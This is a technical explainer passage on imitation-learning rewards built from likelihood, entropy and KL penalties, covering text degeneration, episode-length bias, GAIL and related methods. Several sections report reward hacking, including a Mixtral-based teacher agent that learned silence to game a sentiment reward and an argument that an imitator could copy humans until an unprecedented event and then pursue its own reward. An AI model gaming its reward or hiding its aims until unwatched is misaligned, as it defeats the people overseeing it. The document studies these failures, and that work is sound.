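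Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. Its log-probability is −511, compared with −673 for any particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails. But the chance of getting exactly 600 heads, in any order, is about 2.6%, while the chance of getting 1,000 heads is around 1 in $10^{222}$. Information theorists call a sequence *typical* if its average log-probability per step is close to minus the entropy, which is −0.673 here. Long samples are almost always typical, but the most probable sequence is not. Similarly, a model of handwritten digits often assigns its highest likelihood to a blank background, although every training image contains a digit.

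A well-known demonstration of this used language models. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue passages from web pages in several ways. One method took the most probable token each time. Another, beam search, kept several candidate continuations at once and looked for the one with the highest total probability. The researchers also drew tokens at random from the model's distribution, and tried nucleus sampling, which does the same but leaves out the least probable tokens.

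| Text | Perplexity | Average log-probability per token | Passages ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | −2.52 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | −0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | −0.39 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | −3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, top 95% | 13.13 | −2.57 | 0.36% |

(The log-probabilities are the negative logarithms of the perplexities.) The two methods that seek high probability produced text that GPT-2 found much more probable than human writing, and much of it was repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. Repeating text is therefore like the stationary car, in that the first repetition is unlikely but later ones become more likely. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) measured the same tendency in another model. When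 that model always chose the most probable token, it repeated 43% of its short word sequences, compared with 0.5% for people.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which makes human language inherently less predictable than the text a model rates most probable. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes much of the problem to repetition in the training data. Both explanations are compatible with the coin example, which implies that the most probable text will be untypical even under a perfect model, but not that it will be repetitive. GPT-2 was also far from perfect. Plain sampling from it produced text with almost twice the perplexity of the human passages, whereas the two would have been about equal if its distribution had matched human writing.

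An agent's sequence of actions can be unusual even if each action looks ordinary on its own. In one planning task that Cao and colleagues used, people choose one of several doors and then make further choices. GPT-5.6 Luna with a full memory had a higher likelihood score than the human average on this task. But it repeated its previous choice of door 95.8% of the time, compared with an average of 49.5% in sequences simulated from the human model.

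### Ending early and padding

The likelihood reward also affects how long an episode lasts. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) explain how any reward's sign can affect episode length. Simulators usually give zero reward after an episode ends. If the reward for every step is positive, the agent gains by keeping the episode going, and it may circle among familiar states without finishing the task. If every reward is negative, it gains by ending the episode as soon as possible.

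*DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a minimal test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should end the episode. An imitation method with a built-in bias towards short or long episodes passes one version and fails the other.

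*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in larger tasks. Agents with only positive rewards always ran until the time limit and never learned the task. Agents with only negative rewards did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, these agents had shorter episodes but succeeded less often.

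The log-probability of a discrete action is never positive, so the likelihood reward encourages an agent to end episodes early. Suppose a crash ends the episode, and the reference model gives the action that causes it a probability of one in a million. The agent receives a reward of −13.8 for that action and nothing afterwards. If continuing to drive as people do gives a reward of −0.898 per step, crashing gives a higher total reward whenever more than 15 steps remain.

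Kostrikov and colleagues address the problem by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero. Penalizing the agent when ending is improbable is not enough, because it would receive that penalty once and avoid the penalties for all later steps. GPT-2 assigns a probability to ending a text at each point, so a text that stops too soon does receive such a penalty. Yet when Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search with 64 or more candidates, it tended to end the text immediately after the prompt.

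Engineers can also shift the reward so that it is sometimes positive. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) does this by taking the log-probability of the correct action and subtracting the log-probability of choosing it at random. Unlike the likelihood reward, this doesn't score the agent's own action. With four possible actions, a probability of 0.999 earns +1.38, while a probability of 0.001 earns about −5.5, so a single rare action can outweigh several good predictions.

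Shifting the likelihood reward in this way replaces one bias with another. With three possible actions, the shift adds 1.10 per step. Driving on as people do then earns +0.20 per step, but sitting still at a probability of 0.98 earns +1.08, so the agent gains by sitting still for as long as it can. If every episode has the same length, the shift doesn't change which policy is best.

Another option is to divide the total reward by the number of steps. An agent that makes ten decisions as people do then averages −0.898. If it also waits for 90 more steps, each with a probability of 0.98, its average rises to −0.11. The average rises because the penalties for waiting are so small, even though the extra steps contain almost no behaviour worth imitating.

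### Continuous actions

For continuous actions such as braking force, the reference model gives a probability density. *GEM* (2026), for instance, scores candidate actions by their log-density under a mixture of bell curves fitted to recorded behaviour. For a single bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$\log p(a)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

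Because $\sigma$ has the same units as the action, the reward depends on which units are used. In the earlier braking example, 60% of drivers brake at around 4 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² among them. Braking at exactly 4 m/s² has a log-density of −0.23. If engineers measure the same deceleration in multiples of g, the log-density is +2.06. The reward for the most common action is now positive, although the behaviour is the same, so the agent may gain by prolonging episodes of variable length.

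Changing units in this way shifts all rewards by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action in a state scores highest. But a nonlinear change of variable, such as modelling stopping distance instead of braking force, can move the density's peak to a different action.

The density also has no upper limit, because $-\log\sigma$ grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches zero. If stationary drivers barely vary their controls and the model fits them with a standard deviation of 0.001, holding the controls at their average position earns almost +6 per step. The incentive to seek predictable states is then much stronger than with discrete actions, where the best possible reward is zero. Dividing the actions into bins restores that upper limit, but the bin width affects the scores.

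### States the reference model has never seen

In the examples so far, the reference model was exactly right. In practice it is reliable only in states like those in the recordings, and the agent can reach other states. The two driving policies described earlier differ only outside the lane, where one steers back and the other steers into the ditch. If engineers froze the second policy as the reference model, an agent that left its lane would earn a high reward for driving into the ditch. The cloned model's errors in unfamiliar states become errors in the reward, and reinforcement learning may find and exploit them because it searches for high scores.

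Escontrela and colleagues saw a mild case in the video game Pong. The opponent never scored in their training videos. When the opponent did score against a learning agent, the agent began to play erratically, because the video model had been trained only on scoreboards that showed zero for the opponent. Hiding the scoreboard made play more stable.

Reference models can also extrapolate well. In another experiment, the same group trained a video model on two kinds of robot arm performing partly different tasks. One arm then learned to handle a saucepan using the model's reward, although the training data had no examples of that arm doing the task.

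Cao and colleagues list extrapolation as a limitation of their scores. Their networks predicted held-out human choices well, but those choices followed human histories, and a language model can produce histories that no participant did. They suggest collecting human responses to the agents' histories to test directly whether the networks predict those responses accurately. This would again require human participants, whom the likelihood reward seemed to make unnecessary.

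### Training Llama-2 on its own likelihood

In an early demonstration, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on this reward (*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). They split each Wikipedia passage into a 64-token prompt and a continuation of up to 320 tokens. The reward was the average log-likelihood per token under a frozen copy of the original model. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy.

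The paper prints this reward as $-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\theta_0}(x|y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the continuation and $|y|$ is its length. Taken literally, it would reward a continuation for making its own prompt improbable. The text says that the aim is to maximise the likelihood of the generated sequence, and the results agree with that, so the intended reward must be

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y|x)$$

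Training raised the average log-probability per token to −0.19, compared with −1.95 for the human continuations. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 83% and 14% per token. But the trained model's text was useless. Given a prompt about a stone house in Illinois, it wrote that the design of the house was inspired by the house itself, then copied out the prompt repeatedly. Copying raises the score because a language model can easily predict a passage that has already appeared, and because the score is averaged over length, each extra copy raises it further.

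The researchers also asked a larger Llama model whether a person had written each text, and reported the results as a naturalness score. Human continuations scored 0.73, ordinary samples from the original model 0.20 and the trained model's text 0.01. The researchers consider this judge useful mainly for detecting extreme failures, which include the trained model's repetition of its prompt.

Their remedy is to aim for the score of a human text instead of the highest possible score. For each prompt they take the recorded continuation $y_d$ and use the reward

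$$R_{\text{CfD}}(x,y)=-\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

Text now loses reward if it is too predictable or too surprising. The trained model no longer repeated the prompt, and its naturalness score rose to 0.33. Its average log-likelihood was −1.94, almost the same as the human figure. But Rita and colleagues report that the original model did equally well with the best sampling settings and no reinforcement learning.

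*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) also rewards a small gap between likelihoods instead of a high likelihood. It trains a model to predict the next state of a text-based environment, and checks whether a frozen language model assigns about the same likelihood to the recorded next action after the predicted state as after the real one. Both likelihoods are for the same action, so a gap of zero is a sensible target. Rita and colleagues, by contrast, compare two different texts, and people could have continued the same prompt in many ways with different scores.

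This matters because squared error favours the average. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of human continuations have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the agent's scores have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The agent doesn't see which continuation the person wrote, so its expected penalty is

$$(m-\mu)^2+v+\sigma^2$$

A perfect imitator has $m=\mu$ and $v=\sigma^2$, so its penalty is $2\sigma^2$, while an agent that always scores exactly $\mu$ has a penalty of only $\sigma^2$. The remedy corrects the average score but still penalises variation around it. After averaging over the human continuations, the reward for each text is again a fixed number, so by the linearity result some deterministic policy is optimal.

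Rita and colleagues found that the distribution of the trained model's scores closely matched the human distribution, but they pooled many prompts in that comparison. Some subjects are easier to predict than others, so differences between prompts could produce a realistic overall spread even if the model's scores varied too little on each prompt.

At the yellow light, human scores average −0.898 with a variance of 0.315. A perfect imitator therefore has an expected penalty of 0.63, and an agent that always brakes has one of 0.47. An agent that always keeps its speed has the lowest, 0.41, because its score of −1.20 is the closest of the three possible scores to the human average. In this case, the remedy leads the agent to always choose the second most common human action instead of the most common.

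An agent that makes many decisions per episode can match the human average with a different mix of actions. For example, an agent that brakes at 78% of lights, accelerates at 22% and never keeps its speed also averages −0.898, but it accelerates more than twice as often as humans do.

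## Adding entropy or a KL penalty to recover the human spread

A likelihood reward is fixed, so the agent earns the most by repeating whichever action scores highest. The usual remedy is to reward variety as well, by adding the entropy of the agent's own policy to the objective. The average likelihood reward equals minus the policy's entropy minus its reverse KL, so adding the entropy back leaves only the KL term:

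$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log p(a)]+H(\pi)=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

This total is zero when the policy equals the reference model $p$ and negative otherwise. In the yellow-light example, the agent that always brakes has the highest likelihood reward of the three policies, but the lowest total once entropy is included. Its total is −0.511, compared with −0.227 for the agent that brakes 90% of the time and zero for a perfect imitator.

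Engineers can get the same effect by taking the likelihood reward and subtracting the log-probability of the agent's action under its own policy. The result, $\log p(a)-\log\pi(a)$, is the logarithm of the density ratio. The agent that brakes too often receives −0.41 for braking and +1.61 for accelerating. As it accelerates more, the reward for accelerating shrinks, and once its policy matches human behaviour, the reward for every action is zero.

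### How much entropy to add

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms include an entropy bonus, but engineers usually tune its weight. Let the weight be $c$. For a single choice, factoring out $c$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log p(a)]+c\,H(\pi)=c\log Z-c\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\Big\|\,\frac{p^{1/c}}{Z}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_a p(a)^{1/c}$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy, so the best policy is proportional to $p^{1/c}$. Sampling one token from a language model at temperature $c$ uses the same formula.

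| Entropy weight $c$ | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% |

Only an entropy weight of 1 recovers the human frequencies. A smaller weight exaggerates the majority's choice, and a larger one makes the agent more erratic than people.

The weight also determines whether the agent still gains by blocking the junction. Under the likelihood reward alone, driving on as people do for 50 steps earned about −45, while stopping abruptly and waiting earned −5.6. With entropy added at a weight of 1, driving on loses 0.898 per step in log-probability and regains 0.898 in entropy, for a total of zero. Always stopping still loses 4.61, because an action chosen with certainty has no entropy to offset the penalty. Even if the agent then waits exactly as people in a stationary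 car do, which loses nothing more, its total is 4.61 lower than if it had driven on. Crashing to end the episode no longer helps either, because the steps the agent avoids would have lost it nothing.

At a weight of 0.5, the cancellation is incomplete. The agent can get at most −0.39 per step in the busy junction, or about −19 over 50 steps, so stopping and waiting again gives a higher total, about −5.6. At a weight of 2, it can get +0.99 per step in the junction but only +0.25 in a stationary car. It then gets more reward by seeking situations where people have many options and staying in them as long as it can.

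### Combining a likelihood reward with a KL penalty

Engineers often want an agent to pursue a goal while staying close to human behaviour. Suppose they give it a task reward $r(a)$, add a likelihood reward with weight $\alpha$, and subtract a reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Expanding the penalty turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(a)+(\alpha+\beta)\log p(a)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

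This has the same form as before, so for a single choice the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a)\propto p(a)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Without the likelihood reward ($\alpha=0$), the agent starts from the human distribution and shifts probability towards actions with a high task reward. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior.

Adding the likelihood reward might seem to pull the agent more firmly towards human behaviour. In fact the KL penalty alone already has its optimum at the human distribution, and the extra reward pushes the agent past it. With no task reward and $\alpha=\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $p^2$, so the agent brakes 78% of the time, keeps its speed 20% and accelerates 2%. People brake six times as often as they accelerate, and the agent does so 36 times as often. (This formula and its figures follow from the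 definitions above and do not come from a published paper.)

Some sharpening can still be useful if the reference model is imperfect. Suppose the model has the human proportions right but wrongly gives a 1% probability to going into reverse. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising cuts reversing to 0.02%, but it also cuts accelerating from 9.9% to 2.2%. Nucleus sampling removes the least probable tokens for a similar reason. Both methods suppress low-probability outputs, whether these are rare human actions or modelling errors.

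### The direction of the penalty

A penalty can also use forward KL, from people to the agent. The best policy for a single choice among actions that people take is then

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\beta\,p(a)}{\lambda-r(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The difference shows when the task reward favours something people seldom do. Here accelerating earns 1 and the other two actions earn nothing:

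| Penalty | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.2$ | 3.8% | 1.9% | 94.3% |
| Forward KL, $\beta=0.2$ | 11.7% | 5.9% | 82.4% |
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.05$ | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 160 million | almost always |
| Forward KL, $\beta=0.05$ | 3.0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |

As the penalty's weight is reduced, the probability of the less rewarding human actions falls exponentially fast under reverse KL, but roughly in proportion to the weight under forward KL. Forward KL is therefore better for preserving the variety of human behaviour.

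A forward KL penalty is much worse than a reverse one at excluding behaviour that people never show. Suppose the agent gets the reward of 1 for going into reverse, which no driver does. A reverse KL penalty of any weight rules this out. With a forward penalty of weight 0.2, the best agent reverses at 80% of yellow lights and divides the remaining 20% among the other actions in exactly the human proportions. Forward KL penalises reversing only because it leaves less probability for the actions people do take.

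Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, favour reverse KL because an outcome that is impossible under the base policy remains impossible under any policy with a finite penalty. They compare it with a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others. They prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the reward. Even with a perfect model of human drivers, an agent allowed to move a tenth of its probability could move that whole tenth to reversing.

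The two directions also need different data. Reverse KL requires the reference model's probabilities for the agent's actions. Forward KL can use recorded human actions directly, by adding the behavioural-cloning loss to the training objective. This constrains the agent only in the states that people visited.

### Matching where people go

Like the likelihood reward, a penalty that compares only action distributions does not charge the agent for being in states that people avoid. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, apply the entropy identity to occupancy measures instead. If $\rho_h$ is the human occupancy measure, and both measures are scaled to add up to one,

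$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_h)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}[\log\rho_h(s,a)]+H(\rho_\pi)$$

The reward is now the log-density of the state and action together. In the stationary car example, the likelihood reward penalised waiting by only 0.02 per step. If people spend only one moment in 100,000 standing still in the middle of a junction, the joint reward penalises waiting there by about 11.5 per step. The entropy term encourages the agent to spread its time over different situations. Without it, the agent would stay in the most common human situation it could find, perhaps waiting at a red light.

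Both terms are hard to compute. The human density must be estimated from a limited set of recordings, and the agent's occupancy measure has no formula because it depends on how the world responds to the agent. Kim and colleagues replace the occupancy measure's entropy with a lower bound made of the policy's entropy and the mutual information between successive states, which measures how much one state helps predict the next. The bound assumes that the world is deterministic and that different actions lead to different next states. It is also loose, so raising it may not improve the match by the same amount.

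They tested the method on five simulated robots, with trained agents rather than people as the experts. Given one demonstration, the version with an energy-based density model reached about the expert's score on all five. On the humanoid, the hardest, it scored 5,305, compared with 5,417 for the expert, 353 for behavioural cloning and 204 for Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. It also needed roughly a tenth as much interaction with the simulator as the adversarial method did.

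Changing the weight on the mutual-information term showed that a high task score and good imitation can conflict. The researchers measured the reverse KL between the agent's and the expert's action distributions in the states the agent reached, then divided it by the reverse KL for a random policy.

| Weight on mutual information | Score of the running "cheetah" robot | Reverse KL, relative to random |
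|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,658 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 |
| Expert | 4,142 | 0 |

With no weight on this term, the robot ran faster than the expert. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent concentrating on the expert's most common trajectories, much as the sharpened driver concentrates on braking. Their best setting puts a weight of 0.2 on the policy's entropy and 0.005 on the mutual information. These weights are lower than the bound requires, so the method as tested does not maximise the bound exactly.

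### Energy rewards from human motion

Kim and colleagues' best density model learns an *energy function*, which gives the log-density of each point up to an unknown constant. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to motion-capture recordings of people. These recordings show how a body moved but not which muscles produced the movement, so NEAR scores pairs of successive body positions instead of states and actions.

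Natural movements occupy a tiny part of the space of possible movements, and an untrained agent starts far outside it. A density fitted tightly to the recordings would give the agent little indication of how to improve. NEAR therefore adds random noise to the recorded movements at several levels and trains a network, the energy function, whose slope points from each noisy movement back to the original. With enough noise, this function covers even the movements of an untrained agent. Training starts with the noisiest version of this function, switches to a less noisy one when the agent's average reward rises, and switches back when it falls.

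NEAR finishes training its energy functions before reinforcement learning begins, whereas an adversarial method keeps retraining its discriminator. Diwan (2024) points out in an earlier master's thesis on NEAR that this retraining can give the same movement a high reward early in training and a low one later, whether or not it resembles human motion. A fixed energy function avoids these shifts. NEAR loses part of this advantage because it switches between noise levels, and Diwan and colleagues report that rewards often dropped suddenly after a switch.

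One experiment on a simulated humanoid compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which uses a discriminator. Pose error is the distance between the agent's body positions and the recorded ones.

| Movement (number of recordings) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 |
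| Mummy-style walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR was closer to the human recordings on a measure of smoothness in four of six movements, but its pose error was clearly higher when it had only one recording. Diwan and colleagues explain that a discriminator only has to tell two sets of movements apart, while NEAR has to learn the shape of the human distribution. Switching noise levels made little difference for walking and running but reduced the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94.

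These tests give little evidence about whether the humanoid reproduces the variety of human walks, because an average pose error doesn't measure how often the agent uses each style of walking. NEAR's reward also has no term for the entropy of the agent's occupancy measure, so at any one noise level it has the usual weakness of a fixed reward.

Errors in a fixed density model also persist, because the procedure doesn't use the agent's behaviour to correct them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, one of the two models assigned high density to some states and actions that the expert's behaviour did not support. A four-legged robot trained on that model settled into those states and actions and scored 555, compared with 4,293 using the energy-based model.

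### A flow-matching reward that keeps changing

*FM-IRL* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's behaviour to update the reward, which makes the method adversarial. It relies on *flow matching*, in which a network learns velocities that carry random noise to realistic data. To score a state-action pair, the method draws random noise, picks a point on the straight line from the noise to the pair, and measures the error in the network's predicted velocity there. The error tends to be small for pairs similar to those the network was trained on.

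The same network has one setting for the expert's data and another for the agent's. If $D_E$ and $D_A$ are its average errors under the two settings, the reward simplifies to

$$r(s,a)=D_A(s,a)-D_E(s,a)$$

A pair gets a higher reward if it looks typical of the expert and untypical of the agent. The researchers retrain the network on new agent data in each round. They use the reward to train a small, fast policy, which avoids the difficulty of training a flow-matching policy by reinforcement learning.

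FM-IRL had the best final result on five of six simulated tasks, again with trained agents as the experts. It picked up a block in 99.8% of attempts, compared with 85.4% for the best rival, and rotated a cube in hand in 97.9%, compared with 93.2%. In a two-legged walking task, FM-IRL scored 4,287, a cloned flow-matching policy scored 2,014, and the expert scored 5,357. With a very poor expert that scored 265, FM-IRL scored 99 and cloning scored 218.

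FM-IRL scored 2,093 when trained on another expert, which scored 1,966. Wan and colleagues count this as robustness to bad demonstrations, which is reasonable if the aim is to walk well. But scoring higher than the expert is also an error when the method is meant to reproduce how the expert walks.

FM-IRL also penalises the squared distance between the policy's actions and actions that the flow model generates. Adding this penalty improved success in the block-picking task. However, the penalty favours the average action over the variety of human actions, as cloning by regression does, even if the flow model represents distinct groups of drivers perfectly.

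### When the human model is unsure

Cohen and colleagues' main objection is that penalising divergence from a cloned reference model may not keep the agent close to people. Cloning lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ and the penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{model})$, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{people})$ can be infinite even when both are small. For example, if people never reverse, and the model matches them except for giving reversing a 1% probability, an agent that copies the model incurs no penalty but will sometimes reverse.

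Such errors are reasonable for an uncertain model. In a situation unlike any in its training data, the data don't rule out many actions that people would never take, so the model gives those actions some probability. An agent with a task reward can then search these actions for the ones with the highest reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove how far this can go for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. The imitator gives simpler programs more weight, halving it for each extra bit of length. For any program that fits the recorded behaviour, a second program can copy it until some unprecedented event occurs and then pursue the agent's reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well, so the recordings cannot reduce the second program's share of the weight. If the second program needs $\Delta$ more bits, that share is about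 $2^{-\Delta}$.

An agent that waits for the event and then pursues its reward therefore has a total KL of at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ were 100, the total would be at most about 69 nats, which is within a limit averaging 0.1 nats per step for an episode of 690 steps. Collecting more human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

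The stopped car shows how a task reward can outweigh a one-off penalty. Stopping and waiting for 50 steps has a probability of 0.36% under the human model. Suppose a badly designed task reward gives 10 for exactly this behaviour and 0 for anything else, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of this behaviour by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the agent blocks the junction in 98.8% of episodes.

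Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice by training an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral itself wrote the student's lines, and the agent's reward depended on how positive they sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with total KL capped at 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the agent's KL accumulated early, and continuing the silence added little. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more of these rewards into the episode.

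With 10 nats, the agent could produce this pattern only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, still preferred the original model's teaching in 85% of comparisons, and in 89% of those with the 20-nat agent. A budget of 10 nats covers behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 ($e^{10}$) conversations. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers keep answering with silence less often than that, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. Their estimate of how rare such teachers are is a guess about Mixtral's training data. They also acknowledge that the experiment differs from their proof, because Mixtral is not an idealised imitator and the silence, though simple, was not simple *because* it was optimal.

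The objection is much weaker when the agent has no task reward. The best policy under the KL objective is then the reference model itself, so the agent copies the model's errors but has no incentive to make them worse.

Work on language models trained with a reward model of human preferences supports parts of the concern, although it mostly attributes the problem to errors in the reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (*Gradient Regularization*, 2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the agent near the text on which the reward model is accurate, but also limits what the agent can learn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. According to *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the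 penalty can fail when the reward model occasionally overestimates the reward by a huge amount.

One response is to train the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the KL penalty was unnecessary with such a model, though it greatly improved results with an ordinary one. This training addresses reward errors in new situations, but does not establish whether the agent behaves like a person in them.

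Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator instead. It uses a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the set contains the true model, no action's probability exceeds the human one, so a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues did not test one. It would also need people available to help, as DAgger does, although an earlier proof shows that the chance of a request falls towards zero over time.

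## Learning the reward from a discriminator

Adversarial imitation learning replaces the frozen reference model with a discriminator and keeps retraining it on the agent's latest behaviour. If the agent finds a strange action that scores well, the discriminator's next training batch will contain many examples of that action labelled as the agent's, so the action's score should fall.

### The GAIL training loop

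Ho and Ermon called their method generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in a simulator, producing a fresh set of state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator takes a small training step towards telling these pairs from the recorded human ones.
3. Each of the agent's pairs receives a reward computed from the discriminator's output.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to earn more of this reward.

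Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk, with trained agents as the experts. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's score, even with the fewest demonstrations. On the humanoid task it matched the expert every time, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's score. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, which was reaching for a target with a robot arm. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

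### What the best discriminator computes

Let $D(s,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from a person. (Ho and Ermon use $D$ for the probability that it came from the agent, so their formulas look reversed.) Given equal numbers of human and agent pairs, training maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_h(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the people and the agent, scaled to add up to one. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can choose its output for each pair separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(s,a)$ to zero gives $\rho_h/D=\rho_\pi/(1-D)$, so

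$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_h(s,a)}{\rho_h(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1-D^*(s,a)}=\log\frac{\rho_h(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

The left side of the second equation is the discriminator's logit $\ell$, the number it outputs before converting it to a probability. The best possible logit is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio. If the two sets of data differ in size, every logit shifts by the same constant.

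An occupancy measure combines how often an agent is in a state with what it does there, so this logarithm has two parts. If $d_h(s)$ and $d_\pi(s)$ are the shares of time that people and the agent spend in state $s$,

$$\ell(s,a)=\log\frac{d_h(s)}{d_\pi(s)}+\log\frac{p(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The term for actions is the same as in a reverse KL penalty. The term for states penalises the agent for being where people seldom are, as Kim and colleagues' joint reward does, but a classifier can learn it without estimating the human density. If people spend one moment in 100,000 standing still in a junction and the agent spends one moment in ten doing so, the state term is −9.2 for every step the agent waits there.

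### A reward that changes with the agent

Suppose the agent that brakes at 90% of yellow lights approaches them exactly as people do, so that only the action term matters. The best discriminator's logits are then −0.41 for braking, +1.32 for keeping speed and +1.61 for accelerating. If the reward is simply the logit, the actions that the agent takes less often than people do get the highest rewards. Adding the gradients to the agent's logits once changes its probabilities to about 87.3% for braking, 10.3% for keeping speed and 2.4% for accelerating, which is closer to the human frequencies.

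If engineers stopped retraining the discriminator at this point, its output would be a fixed reward, and the best policy would be to accelerate at every light. The same problem applies to any frozen classifier, including a language model that judges whether text looks human. Retraining prevents this by lowering the logit for accelerating as the agent accelerates more, until the agent's behaviour matches the human behaviour and all three logits are zero.

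If the agent then drifts to braking 70% of the time, the retrained logit for braking becomes −0.15, which pushes the agent back towards the human rate. An entropy bonus would make the best policy more random than the people it imitates. GAIL's objective allows this bonus, but Ho and Ermon used it on only one task, with a weight of 0.001.

### Four ways to turn the logit into a reward

There are several ways to turn the logit into a reward. GAIL uses $-\log(1-D)$. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which also tries to recover the goal behind the expert's behaviour, uses the logit itself. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compare these two rewards with $\log D$, which they call the GAIL heuristic, and with FAIRL, a version of AIRL that Ghasemipour and colleagues designed for forward KL.

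| Method | Reward | Brake | Keep speed | Accelerate | Any action, at a match | Associated divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.51 | 1.56 | 1.79 | 0.69 | Jensen–Shannon |
| AIRL | $\ell$ | −0.41 | 1.32 | 1.61 | 0 | Reverse KL |
| GAIL heuristic | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −0.92 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.69 | Unnamed |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.27 | −4.96 | −8.05 | 0 | Forward KL |

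The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two. It treats people and agent symmetrically and is never infinite.

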